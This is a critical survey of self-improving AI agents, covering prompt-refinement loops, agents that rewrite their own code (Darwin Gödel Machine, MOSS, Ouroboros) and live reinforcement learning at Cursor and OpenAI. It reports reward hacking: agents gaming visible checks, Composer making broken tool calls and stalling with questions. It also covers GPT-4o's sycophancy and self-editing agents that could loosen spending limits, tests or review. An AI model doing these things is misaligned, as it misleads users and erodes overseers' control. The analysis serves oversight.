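Chen and colleagues scored 30 successive versions of the agent's prompts and skills on the same fixed test set. The score rose from 78.2 to 89.0. It peaked at 89.5 with version 19, so the last eleven rounds brought no net gain, and some versions did worse than the one before. They warn that fixing one kind of failure can harm other tasks. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists improving a harness without such regressions as an open problem.

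Chen and colleagues also compared the original agent with the upgraded one. Factual correctness rose from 75.8 to 86.3 out of 100, and average latency fell by 41.3%, from 26.4 to 15.5 seconds. They present these as results from a live product, but they measured them on 500 test questions: 400 that they had curated internally and 100 that an AI agent generated from trending topics.

We can't credit the harness loop with all of this improvement because the upgrade also included a newly trained database model. On the team's database tests, that model was more than 50% faster than its base model, so it may account for much of the fall in latency. In real traffic, the upgraded agent seems to need fewer tool calls. The share of requests that needed at least two was 73.3% in the playoffs and 89.1% in the off-season, then 33.6% after the upgrade. But the upgrade coincided with a new season, which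 brought different questions.

The reported 158.1% gain in "richness" is even weaker evidence, because Chen and colleagues measure richness by answer length. The average answer grew from about 241 to 622 characters. Some of the extra text may be useful, but padding would raise the score just as much, and the evidence rule itself makes answers longer whenever the agent has to explain what it couldn't find.

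A more basic problem is that the Feedback Engine, which diagnoses failures and proposes repairs, also scores the candidates. The separate model in the fourth step checks the wording and scope of an edit, not whether the agent's answers improved. Melnyk and Dai forbid this arrangement in their tool at Google. In the Curry case, the missing playoff figures counted as a failure because the evaluation convention required them. An engine that applies this convention will flag the old answer, propose a repair and then give the edited agent a higher score for following the convention. If most users who ask about a player's career want only regular-season figures, the score would rise while the answers got worse for them.

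The risk is smaller for plain facts than for matters of judgement, such as how much an answer should cover, because the team checks confirmed factual errors against outside sources. Testing on held-out cases doesn't reduce the risk, because the same engine scores those cases too.

The 30-round result is probably the best evidence for the loop, since it tracks changes to prompts and skills over time. It would be more convincing if Chen and colleagues had also run the loop without the audit or the replay, because we don't know which of the seven steps produce the benefit.

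### Searching for edits without a diagnosis

Chen and colleagues' system proposes an edit only after diagnosing a cause. Prompt optimizers instead try variations of a prompt, score each one on a set of tasks, and build on the variations that do well.

The simplest version is greedy search, which accepts the first improvement it finds and continues from there. Salesforce's *Toward Self-Improving Agents* recommends starting with it because recent research suggests that it often does as well as more complex methods with fewer evaluations. Other optimizers differ mainly in how they choose the next variation. According to Chen and colleagues, Promptbreeder evolves both the prompts and the instructions for changing them, while GEPA uses the agent's reasoning, tool calls and outputs to guide its changes. Unlike a score alone, a trace can show what went wrong, such as the agent calling the wrong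 tool.

An optimizer finds whatever raises the score it was given. If that score comes from a few dozen traces, a prompt with some of the answers written into it may score highest. A team can guard against this by putting the optimizer's best prompt through the same audit and held-out replay as an edit based on a diagnosis.

### Rules from expert auditors

In *Trace2Policy* (2026), Zha, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese logistics company SF Express start from traces of people at work. Their system handles disputes over who is liable for damaged parcels, in which auditors approve or reject each appeal and assign it a category. Software recorded two expert auditors handling 555 cases, and models turned the usable recordings into written rules.

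The team then refined the rules in rounds. In each round, they applied the rules to a batch of cases, grouped the errors by cause (a missing rule, a wrong rule or a conflict between rules) and patched each cause once. Patching causes instead of individual errors takes fewer edits, so there are fewer chances to break something.

An early rule was to reject an appeal if the record carried a code for shared liability. Two rounds later, accuracy on a fresh batch was 70%, down from 90% in the previous round. The rule was flawed because the company's software displays the current liability code, which a reviewer may have changed during the review whose outcome the agent has to predict. The revised rule relied on the reviewer's described actions instead, and accuracy returned to 90%. Each batch had only 10 to 20 cases, so these changes reflect only a few decisions. Still, nobody could have found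 the mistake by reading the rule, because it came from how the software works.

For production, a human curator wrote the rules as code and extended it over 22 days of daily refinement. The result was 1,193 lines of Python that make no model calls. When a case has no decisive evidence, the code approves it. About three quarters of appeals succeed anyway, so the natural comparison is a program that approves everything:

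| Cases | Number | Accuracy if every case is approved | Accuracy of the rule code | Rejections the code found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to develop the code | 993 | 74.6% | 79.6% | 39% |
| Held out | 1,462 | 76.6% | 77.3% | 29% |
| Recent week | 894 | 74.6% | 76.8% | 34% |

The held-out accuracy of 77.3% has a 95% interval of 75.3% to 79.3%, so on accuracy alone we can't distinguish the code from a program that approves every appeal. The code is more useful than such a program because it finds 29% of the cases that should be rejected, but only about half of its rejections are correct. The recent week isn't an independent test, because the curator wrote some of the rules in response to patterns in those cases.

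Zha and colleagues describe the study as a 22-day deployment covering 3,349 cases, but that total combines the three sets in the table, and the team drew the first two before the 22 days began. The accuracy figures therefore reflect performance on stored cases more than live decisions.

It is also unclear whether code works better than prompts. On the development cases, the code scored 79.6%, while Claude Opus 4.6 with the written rules in its prompt scored 69.8%. Zha and colleagues note that the code had gained extra rules during the 22 days, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of using code. On 139 other cases from the expert recordings, the code scored 74.1%, Opus with the refined rules scored 77.2%, and Opus with no rules scored 82.7%. The refined rules did help Opus choose the right category, raising its accuracy on that measure from 36.7% to 48.0%.

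On the same 139 cases, the unrefined rules lowered Opus's accuracy by 8.6 points but raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.5, a weaker model, by 22.8 points. Zha and colleagues suggest that a strong model may follow a written rule even when it would do better without it. If so, a team that switches models needs to retest all its old prompt edits.

Zha and colleagues also automated the refinement and compared versions with and without a gate, a rule that undid a round's patches if accuracy on the previous batch fell by more than two points. The gate made almost no difference to approve-or-reject accuracy and lowered category accuracy by about five points, probably because it used only 15 cases and didn't take categories into account. One extra wrong decision lowered accuracy by 6.7 points, enough to undo a whole round of patches even if they had made the categories much better.

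But when an experienced practitioner replaced the 62 refined rules with a simple four-rule decision tree without first measuring the effect, average accuracy across five models fell from 78.9% to 66.8% on the validation cases. A test on about a hundred cases would have shown a loss that large, so I think these two results support running larger tests, not fewer.

#### What the human reviewers supply

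Auditors still review every case, with access to the agent's recommendation. Their reviews protect customers from the agent's mistakes, and their decisions serve as labels for measuring and refining the rules. This labeling adds no work because the auditors were already reviewing the cases. When five or more errors with the same cause accumulate, the team starts another round of refinement.

Auditors see the agent's recommendation before they decide, so some may simply agree with it. A wrong recommendation would then be recorded as the correct answer and raise the measured accuracy. Zha and colleagues call this their most important methodological caveat and propose a study in which auditors decide without seeing the agent's output.

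They also expect that high-confidence cases could gradually skip human review, which looks premature. On the 139 cases, the code assigned high confidence to 70% of its correct decisions and 64% of its wrong ones. Skipping review for high-confidence cases would therefore let most of the errors through and remove the labels that reveal them.

### Where Replit's engineers decide

Replit sells an agent that builds complete apps from plain-language descriptions. ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026), a summary of Replit's own account, describes a system that can propose changes to the agent's code as well as its prompts. Its Telescope tool summarises what went wrong in production traces and groups similar failures. Agents then investigate a group, write a fix and open a draft pull request, which is a proposed code change for engineers to review.

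The system tests the fix on ViBench, a benchmark that Replit built from anonymised production requests. The agent has to build a working app from a written specification, and a second agent uses the app to check whether its features work. Replit also A/B tests most changes that affect the agent, giving some users the old version and others the new one, because some updates looked good on controlled tests and then made things worse for real users.

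The loop ends with a recommendation to release the change, keep working on it or drop it. People make the decisions at four points:

- They choose which failures are worth investigating.
- They decide whether to change the agent, smooth out a workflow or redesign that part of the product.
- They decide what the evaluations should reward.
- They approve each launch.

In one case, Telescope found a small but growing group of sessions in which setting up a new environment failed silently, a problem that wasn't obvious from the overall metrics. The loop proposed a patch, added a regression test and ran ViBench to check that ordinary sessions still worked. Engineers approved the change and released it the same day. This shows that human approval can be quick, though ZenML gives no figures for how many proposals engineers reject or how much the agent has improved overall.

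Other companies put approval at a similar point in the process. According to Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude*, a scheduled agent at the software company Warp compares other agents' suggestions with how people responded, then proposes small edits to those agents' skills that can go through ordinary code review. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* describes developer approval as a common starting point, with more steps automated as the team comes to trust its tests. Salesforce argues that manual approval works for one or two agents, but a company with 10 to 100 agents needs more autonomy.

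I think the third of Replit's decisions would be the riskiest to automate. An engineer who approves a launch relies on the test results, and if the tests reward the wrong behaviour, a harmful change can score very well.

### What testing first costs

Much of the delay comes from waiting for evidence. If a team waits for five similar errors, as Zha and colleagues do, a mistake that happens once a week will go uncorrected for about a month. In the sports agent's loop, people also have to review code, deploy the new version and verify the release. Replit's same-day fix avoided most of this wait because the failures were already visible as a group.

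The computation can be substantial as well. Suppose a system like the sports agent's has $n$ held-out questions and $k$ candidate edits, and tries each edit $r$ times on average. If it runs every attempt on every question, one round takes roughly

$$n(kr + 3)$$

agent runs. The extra three passes are for the old version, the combined edits and the shortened version. With 200 questions, five candidates and one attempt each, that comes to 1,600 runs, each of which also needs scoring. Chen and colleagues don't publish their costs, but validation also took up most of GEPA's input tokens in the comparison with ACE.

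Automated refinement can still be cheap compared with expert time. Zha and colleagues put one eight-round run at $5–$10 and two to three hours, versus about 70 hours of expert work for the manual version. That price excludes the auditors' labels, which a company would have to pay for if it doesn't already review every case.

Someone also has to build the tests and keep them up to date. *Vibe Check*, by Georgian, which created ViBench with Replit, reports that Replit runs the benchmark about ten times a week. Each run needs isolated machines on which agents can build and test whole apps.

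The sports agent is easier to replay than most, because its tools mainly look things up. A retail agent's tools can cancel orders and send money, so the shop would need a simulated order system before it could safely compare two versions of its refund prompt. Building one would be a lot of work to fix a $5 error, but the shop could reuse it to test every later edit.

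## Agents that rewrite their own code

Replit's agents can draft changes to the agent's code, but engineers decide whether to release them. Other systems let an agent rewrite the program that runs it, with much less human involvement. That program controls what input the model receives, which tools it can call and what happens when a call fails.

Editing the agent's program can repair faults that changing the prompt can't. If the program sends a message to the wrong conversation or mixes up two tool results, the model never gets the right information, so better instructions won't help. Code can also check for a problem every time a run reaches the relevant point, whereas an agent has to retrieve a stored lesson and then follow it, as the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

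The same program may also contain the code that restrains the agent. Suppose the shop lets its agent approve refunds of up to $100. If that limit is in a file the agent can edit, the agent could raise the limit while trying to fix something else, such as complaints about slow refunds. It could also weaken the test that decides whether its next version is good enough.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

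Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2007) was a theoretical design for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for a language-model agent in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a benchmark test. (They are not the team behind ACE.)

Their system starts from one simple programming agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats four steps:

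1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours high scorers with few descendants, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks, and archives it if it can still edit code.

A new agent doesn't have to outscore its parent to enter the archive. This matters because two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

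After 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The model's weights never changed, and the gains came from features such as the ability to replace a few lines instead of a whole file, or to make several attempts and choose the best. The gains also carried over to another benchmark and a newer model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent.

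Scores on the tasks used to guide a search can overstate the improvement. On Polyglot, the gain was 24 points on the 50 tasks that the system used to compare agents, but 16.5 points on the full benchmark. Reading the proposed changes wouldn't have been a good substitute for testing them, because two SWE-bench variants that both aimed to give the agent finer control over file edits scored 23.3% and 40.5%.

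In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that some agent variants gamed a check instead of fixing the fault it was meant to detect. This happened more often when the agents could see the checking code.

The team ran everything in sandboxes and never deployed the resulting agents. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, so the method would be slow for fixing a production problem such as a refund error.

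### Meta-Harness and the value of full traces

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) also searches over code, but Claude Code writes the harnesses for a different model, whose weights stay fixed, rather than for itself. It can open a folder for each earlier candidate that contains the source code, scores and complete traces. The traces are far too long to fit in a prompt, so Claude Code searches them as a programmer would search log files. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files before each round of proposals.

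To find out whether the traces matter, Lee and colleagues ran the search on text-classification tasks with three levels of information:

| What the coding agent could read | Median candidate's accuracy | Best candidate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and model-written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The summaries added almost nothing, which fits the earlier finding by Wang, Panaganti and Zhou that stored traces helped agents more than stored rules and summaries. One of the searches shows how a detailed history can help. The coding agent's early candidates combined structural fixes with a rewritten prompt and did worse than before. The agent identified the prompt as the likely cause, tried the structural changes without it, and eventually switched to a small addition that became the best candidate of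 the run.

On separate test data, the chosen classification harness scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for ACE, and used less than a quarter as much context. Its lead shrank to 2.9 points on nine datasets not used in the search. On olympiad mathematics, a harness that retrieves solved problems scored 4.7 points higher than using no retrieval, but only 1.3 points higher than ordinary keyword search.

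The result on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is weaker evidence. With Claude Opus 4.6, the discovered harness scored 76.4%, against 74.7% for the best hand-built harness that the search started from. The difference is less than two of the 89 tasks, and the search used the same tasks as the final test. Lee and colleagues say setting some tasks aside would have left too little to learn from. They checked the code for text copied from particular tasks, which would catch a stored answer but not subtler tuning to the benchmark.

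### MOSS and repairs to a live agent

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, apply code rewriting to the personal agent OpenClaw. Their system works through six steps:

1. It collects failures. A scheduled job scores recent conversations and puts the weak passages in a batch, and users can flag bad answers themselves. By default, a batch closes at eight passages.
2. It sets a baseline. For each task, a model chooses four to seven things that a good answer should do and grades the original conversation on them. These criteria then stay fixed, so a later attempt can't succeed by changing them.
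3. It writes a change. An outside coding agent, such as Claude Code, finds the cause, plans a repair and edits the program. Separate reviews of the plan and the code can each send the work back.
4. It tests the candidate. MOSS starts the new version in temporary containers, which are isolated copies of the program and its environment, and repeats each failed task several times.
5. It decides whether to continue. The possible verdicts are that the batch is fixed, that another attempt is worthwhile, that the model isn't capable enough, or that no change to this program would help. The number of attempts has a limit.
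6. It replaces the running agent. Once the user agrees, a supervisor outside the container restarts the agent with the new code and keeps the user's memories and settings. If the new version doesn't pass a series of health checks within 90 seconds, the supervisor restores the last working one.

Cai and colleagues give four reasons for tying each rewrite to particular failures instead of trying random mutations. A large program has few places where a random change would help. A live agent has no single benchmark score for identifying good mutations. When real users are on the system, nobody can tell an aimless change from a fault. Users also want the agent to fix the problem they had, and may not want anything else changed. These are good reasons, though "random" understates how directed the Darwin Gödel Machine is, since its agents read their own logs before proposing a feature. The more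 important difference is that MOSS stops when it has dealt with a batch, while the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps exploring.

The team tested one cycle on two office tasks, each in Chinese and English. An outside grader scored the answers from 0 to 1, with a pass mark of 0.75.

| Task | Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find urgent support tickets that missed their deadline | Chinese | 0.33 | 0.53 |
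| Find urgent support tickets that missed their deadline | English | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Trace why restocking jobs fail | Chinese | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Trace why restocking jobs fail | English | 0.21 | 0.90 |

The average rose sharply after one attempt, from 0.25 to 0.61. But the change was tested only on the four tasks it was meant to fix, so we don't know whether it helps or harms anything else. The two versions of the restocking task, with three runs each, also ended up very far apart, which suggests that the size of the gain is uncertain.

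MOSS traced the failures to the way the agent packed several lookups into one command. The program then merged the results without making clear which lookup each came from. The repair added 177 lines across three files to block such commands and attach a hint to results that cover several items. The hint is still text that the model has to follow. A line in the prompt asking for separate lookups might also have worked, but Cai and colleagues didn't try one, so their experiment shows that the loop can write a useful code change but doesn't show that one was necessary.

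Two of MOSS's checks can let faulty versions through. When the scores stop improving, MOSS can end the work at the best level so far, so a candidate may reach the user with some of the batch still broken. The health checks after the replacement test only whether the program is running, so they would catch a version that crashes but not one that promises free cancellation.

### Ouroboros and its live record

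MOSS waits for the user's agreement before it replaces anything. Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Ouroboros*, describe an agent that chooses its own improvements and adopts them after a review by other models. Sometimes improving itself is the whole task, and sometimes it fixes a problem that it met during ordinary work. The owner sets how far this can go:

- In light mode, the agent can't edit its own code.
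- In advanced mode, it can edit ordinary code but not the files that govern its behaviour.
- In pro mode, it can edit those protected files too, if the change passes review.

Each change first goes through automatic checks. The system then computes a fingerprint, a short string derived from the exact text of the change, and a panel of models reviews the change against a written set of principles. The panel can block the change, and a review with too few reviewers doesn't count as a pass. Before saving the change, the system computes the fingerprint again and stops if the two don't match. Without this step, an agent could get a harmless version approved and then save a different one. The system keeps the agent's code in Git, a tool that stores every earlier version, so the agent can return to a reviewed version without a new review.

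Some controls are outside the agent. The agent can't raise its own spending limit with its ordinary tools. A supervisor program handles the owner's stop command before the agent processes it, then shuts down everything the agent has started.

The longest public record comes from an Ouroboros agent called Hope, which talks to people by chat, voice, email and social media. By 6 August 2026, it had run for 161 days and interacted with about 3,600 people. It had saved 1,085 changes to its own code, almost seven a day, and its model use had cost $110,600. Reviewers had considered 1,522 attempted edits. In the recent part of the record, they blocked 63.5%.

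A block rate that high suggests that the review is more than a formality, but Razzhigaev and colleagues report no independent check of whether the blocked edits were bad or the accepted ones good. They acknowledge that the reviewing models may share the agent's blind spots. They recorded no case in which the agent resisted a shutdown, which is reassuring, but observing one agent for five months provides little evidence about rare failures.

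It's also unclear whether Hope got better, because no experiment compares Hope in February with Hope in August on the same tasks. Ouroboros scored well on several benchmarks, including 86.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 after the team removed one success that came from a shortcut. But those tests used fixed versions from a different line of development than Hope's, with self-editing switched off.

The clearest evidence of benefit comes from individual repairs. After people noticed that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice, Hope traced the fault and added a guard against duplicates. Its reviews of its own code also kept failing because the material was too long for the reviewing model. Hope rewrote the step that selects the material so that it keeps the most connected files. This repair was sensible, but the agent now influences which of its files a reviewer sees.

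### What the learner shouldn't be able to edit

An agent that learns by editing code needs some parts of the system to be off-limits. Four are especially important, and putting each off-limits has a drawback.

| Part | If the learner could edit it | Cost of excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Final tests and scoring | It could raise its score without improving | Faulty tests stay faulty until someone else repairs them |
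| Permissions, including the choice of model | It could gain access to tools or data that nobody meant it to have | It has to wait for access it needs |
| Spending limits and the stop command | It could keep running after the owner wants it to stop | Useful work may halt when the budget runs out |
| Release and rollback | It could put an unapproved version live or lose the way back | Good fixes wait for approval |

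A team can give the coding agent the traces that code search depends on and still keep the final tests hidden. In every experiment except Terminal-Bench, Meta-Harness gives the agent full traces from practice tasks and never shows it results from the final test. This requires enough cases for both practice and testing, which is hard with Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks and harder for a fault that appears a few times a month.

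A written rule also protects files and data less well than blocking access to them. In Meta-Harness, the coding agent's instructions list the files it mustn't change. *HERO* (2026), which rebuilt Meta-Harness for a comparison, made the evaluation examples and reference answers inaccessible during the search.

Some teams deliberately let a system change its own tests. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes one that repairs the evaluation code as well as the code that guides the model. This could fix errors like the wrong reference answer in *GRADUS*. But when the test changes, a higher score may mean only that the test got easier. Zhou and colleagues describe a system that keeps its evaluator fixed within each period and changes it between periods, so scores from the same period are comparable. A more cautious option is to let the agent report a suspected fault, have someone else correct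 the test, and score the old and new agents again on the corrected test.

Work cited by Zhou and colleagues supports that caution. Agents' own checks have confidently approved invalid updates, and in one study, failures that had never happened led to lasting harness rules in 15 of 60 runs.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents couldn't edit the process that chose parent agents and maintained the archive. Zhang and colleagues kept that process fixed to save computation, and they would like agents to improve it in future. They may be right that keeping it fixed slows progress, but the system still more than doubled its scores.

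Permissions are harder to separate from ordinary code. MOSS's repair changed the code that runs just before each tool call, which is also a natural place for the shop's $100 refund limit. Locking that code to protect the limit would have prevented the repair, but leaving it open would let the agent change the limit. The shop could instead put the limit in its payment system, which would block larger refunds whatever the agent's program does. The agent has no good reason to change the limit, so the shop loses little by moving it there.

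The choice of model belongs with permissions because, as Razzhigaev and colleagues warn, switching models can change what an agent refuses to do and multiply its costs. Ouroboros therefore treats a switch as a configuration change that leaves an audit record. This means the agent can't simply move to a better model when one appears.

Release controls work only if the agent can't operate them alone. In MOSS, the user normally approves a new version by telling the agent, which runs the command that installs it. Cai and colleagues describe no separate check that the user agreed, so the approval depends on the agent following its instructions. Zep's rule that only an authenticated person can approve a skill would be safer. MOSS's coding agent also runs on the same machine as the supervisor that handles rollback, so its access needs tight limits.

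Ouroboros's pro mode is a compromise that lets the agent change protected files if the reviewing models agree. When a safeguard breaks, as Hope's code review did, the agent can repair it without waiting for a person. But the safeguards are then only as reliable as the reviewing models, and a long series of individually acceptable edits could still gradually weaken the agent's safety behaviour. A spending limit or a stop command rarely needs to change, so avoiding the wait doesn't seem worth the risk. Review code breaks more often, and it may be enough for the agent to write the repair and a person to approve it.

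## Training model weights on live use

A repair to an agent's code leaves the model as it was. Training changes the model itself, and when the training signal comes from users, a company usually applies reinforcement learning (RL). This raises the probability of actions that earned a high reward and lowers the probability of actions that earned a low one. The company repeats the same steps:

1. It serves one version of the model to users.
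2. It records what the model did and how people reacted.
3. It turns each reaction into a number, the reward.
4. It adjusts the weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely.
5. It tests the new version, if it has a gate at all.
6. It releases the new version and starts collecting again.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has described two such loops in unusual detail.

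### Teaching Tab when to say nothing

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which they can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions interrupt people, so Cursor wanted fewer of them. One solution is a separate filter, like the one GitHub Copilot had in 2022, a small statistical model with 11 inputs that suppressed any suggestion scoring below 15%. Cursor instead changed Tab's weights so that the model would stop producing bad suggestions.

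In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

Showing the suggestion therefore beats silence only when $p$ is above 25%. Rewards of $1-c$ and $-c$ would put the threshold at any other value $c$, so the team can choose how pushy the product is. (The real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.)

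The training step relies on the policy gradient, where "policy" means the model seen as a rule for choosing actions:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $J$ for the average reward, $s$ for the state of the user's code, $a$ for the model's action, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ for the probability of that action, and $R$ for the reward. The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. An accepted suggestion moves the weights in that direction, while a rejected one moves them the opposite way, a third as strongly. The update averages these changes over many users.

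### Why the data must be fresh and plentiful

That formula averages over the current model's own actions. After one update, the stored suggestions come from the previous version, so they no longer describe the model Cursor is training. If the new version has stopped making a certain kind of bad suggestion, training on the old data would still penalise those suggestions. The old data also contain no user reactions to what the new version suggests instead. Cursor therefore deploys each new version of Tab and collects on-policy data from it before the next update. In 2025, one cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

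Individual reactions are also noisy. A programmer may reject a good suggestion because she has changed her mind. Averaging reduces this noise slowly, because the standard error of an average over $n$ interactions is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single reward. If $\sigma$ is about 1, it takes 10,000 interactions to estimate the average reward to within roughly 0.02, and 40,000 to halve that margin.

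Live data are also noisier than simulated data because a live user makes a request once and gets one attempt. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explains that a model in simulation can attempt the same task 16 or even 128 times. If 14 of 16 attempts succeed, the training can compare the two failures with the successes. With only one attempt, it's much harder to tell a poor answer from a hard request.

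The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming the same number of requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so almost all of the improvement came from having fewer suggestions to reject. The model was rewarded for this, and it probably makes the editor more pleasant, but the figures don't show that anyone wrote better software.

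### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's programming agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code. It acts over many steps, whereas Tab makes one suggestion at a time. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer on live use. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the post to March 2026. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, turns user responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs regression tests on the new version, including its own CursorBench, and deploys that version if the tests show no significant losses. A cycle takes about five hours.

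The regression tests are a real gate because they don't depend on the reactions that drove the update. The post on Tab mentions no such test between versions. Neither post describes a person approving each new version, which would be hard to do several times a day.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test:

- Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%.
- Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.
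- Latency fell by 10.3%.

An A/B test is better evidence than Chen and colleagues' comparison of July with October, because both groups use the product at the same time. But Cursor gives no sample size, duration or margin of error. The first two measures may overlap with the reward, and Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, declined to describe the reward in the podcast. An edit can also persist because nobody checked it, which is one of the biases always present in user signals.

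Live training supplies only a small part of Composer's ability. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale RL on coding tasks in environments that imitate Cursor sessions. Cassano explains that this simulated training has to come first because people won't use a bad model, so it would never receive the feedback it needs to improve. Live training also leaves expensive processors idle while users' reactions come in, and its failed attempts waste customers' time rather than just computing time.

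Simulations lack real customers, and Jackson and colleagues say it's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it. Cassano adds that a model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake, and then behaves differently than it would in production.

The cycle may have to slow down as agents take on longer tasks. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of an edit, but a background agent might get feedback from its user only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect that feedback to be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result. It will also be harder to work out which of several hundred steps made the result good or bad.

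Cursor used text to address this last problem when training Composer 2.5, which it launched on 18 May 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training procedure inserts a short reminder of the available tools at that point, then trains the model to behave as it would have with the reminder. Cursor attributes the model's improvements to methods like this one and to more training in simulation, including 25 times as many synthetic tasks, rather than to live use.

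### Two rewards that backfired

Composer's live training has twice produced reward hacking, which Cursor describes openly. The first case began with Cursor's data-cleaning rule of discarding training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. The rule seems harmless because broken examples are usually useless for training.

Cursor doesn't publish its reward values, but a simple version shows the problem. Suppose success earns +1 and failure earns −1, and the model faces a task that it has a 20% chance of completing. An honest attempt earns on average

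$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-1) = -0.6.$$

A broken tool call receives neither a reward nor a penalty, because the example never reaches the training data. With these numbers, a broken call is a better option than an honest attempt on any task with less than a 50% chance of success. Training lowers the probability of honest attempts at hard tasks, which raises the probability of everything else, including broken calls. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

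Discarding bad records is safe when they are bad by accident, but here the model's behaviour determined which records Cursor discarded. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures. In the example, a broken call would then score −1, so an honest attempt would be better if it had any chance of success.

The second case was less obvious. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and code it didn't write couldn't lower that reward. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of these questions would have been useful, because answering a question about an ambiguous request is easier than undoing a wrong edit. But a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive never reversed, so the model could gain by continuing to put off the edit. Cursor was monitoring the share of responses with edits and changed the reward. Otherwise,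 that share would have fallen sharply.

Tab's reward has the same feature, since making no suggestion earns zero. This is deliberate, because the user didn't ask for a suggestion. Composer's users have asked for something, so an agent that avoids the task has failed them even if it made no mistakes. A support agent could also learn to avoid tasks. If a wrong refund lowers its reward but handing the customer to a colleague does not, training will teach it to hand off every difficult case.

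### Whether users expose the hacks

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every stage from data collection to reward can contain a flaw. But they argue that the exploits are easier to detect. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while real users want to get something done and will react if they don't. Their reactions alert developers to the flaw behind each hack.

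This is partly right, since people who want code will notice if they keep getting questions. However, Cursor found the second hack by monitoring the rate of edits, and in its post, Cursor doesn't credit user complaints with exposing either hack. The contrast with simulation is also too sharp. When Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on synthetic tasks, monitoring tools caught two hacks without any users: the model had recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and had decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface.

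Jackson and colleagues also say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That is true almost by definition, but it is uncertain whether the reward does capture what users want. Users can expose a hack only if they notice it and dislike it. They may not notice code that works today and fails under heavy load next month, and they may enjoy an answer that flatters them.

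### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of user ratings contributing to a harmful change in a model's weights. GPT-4o was a chat model in ChatGPT, not an agent working with tools, and OpenAI didn't retrain it every few hours as Cursor does with its model.

An OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment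 and doesn't report testing whether the sycophancy disappears without the ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour | Generally good results |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by internal experts | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about tone and style |
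| An evaluation of sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

OpenAI released an update with good numbers despite a few testers' unfavorable impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers hadn't named sycophancy as the problem, but their impressions gave OpenAI a reason to look further.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward used. If the model had learned to win approval without helping users, the test would have counted that approval as a success. Testing on new users doesn't fix this if the company still collects the same ratings from them.

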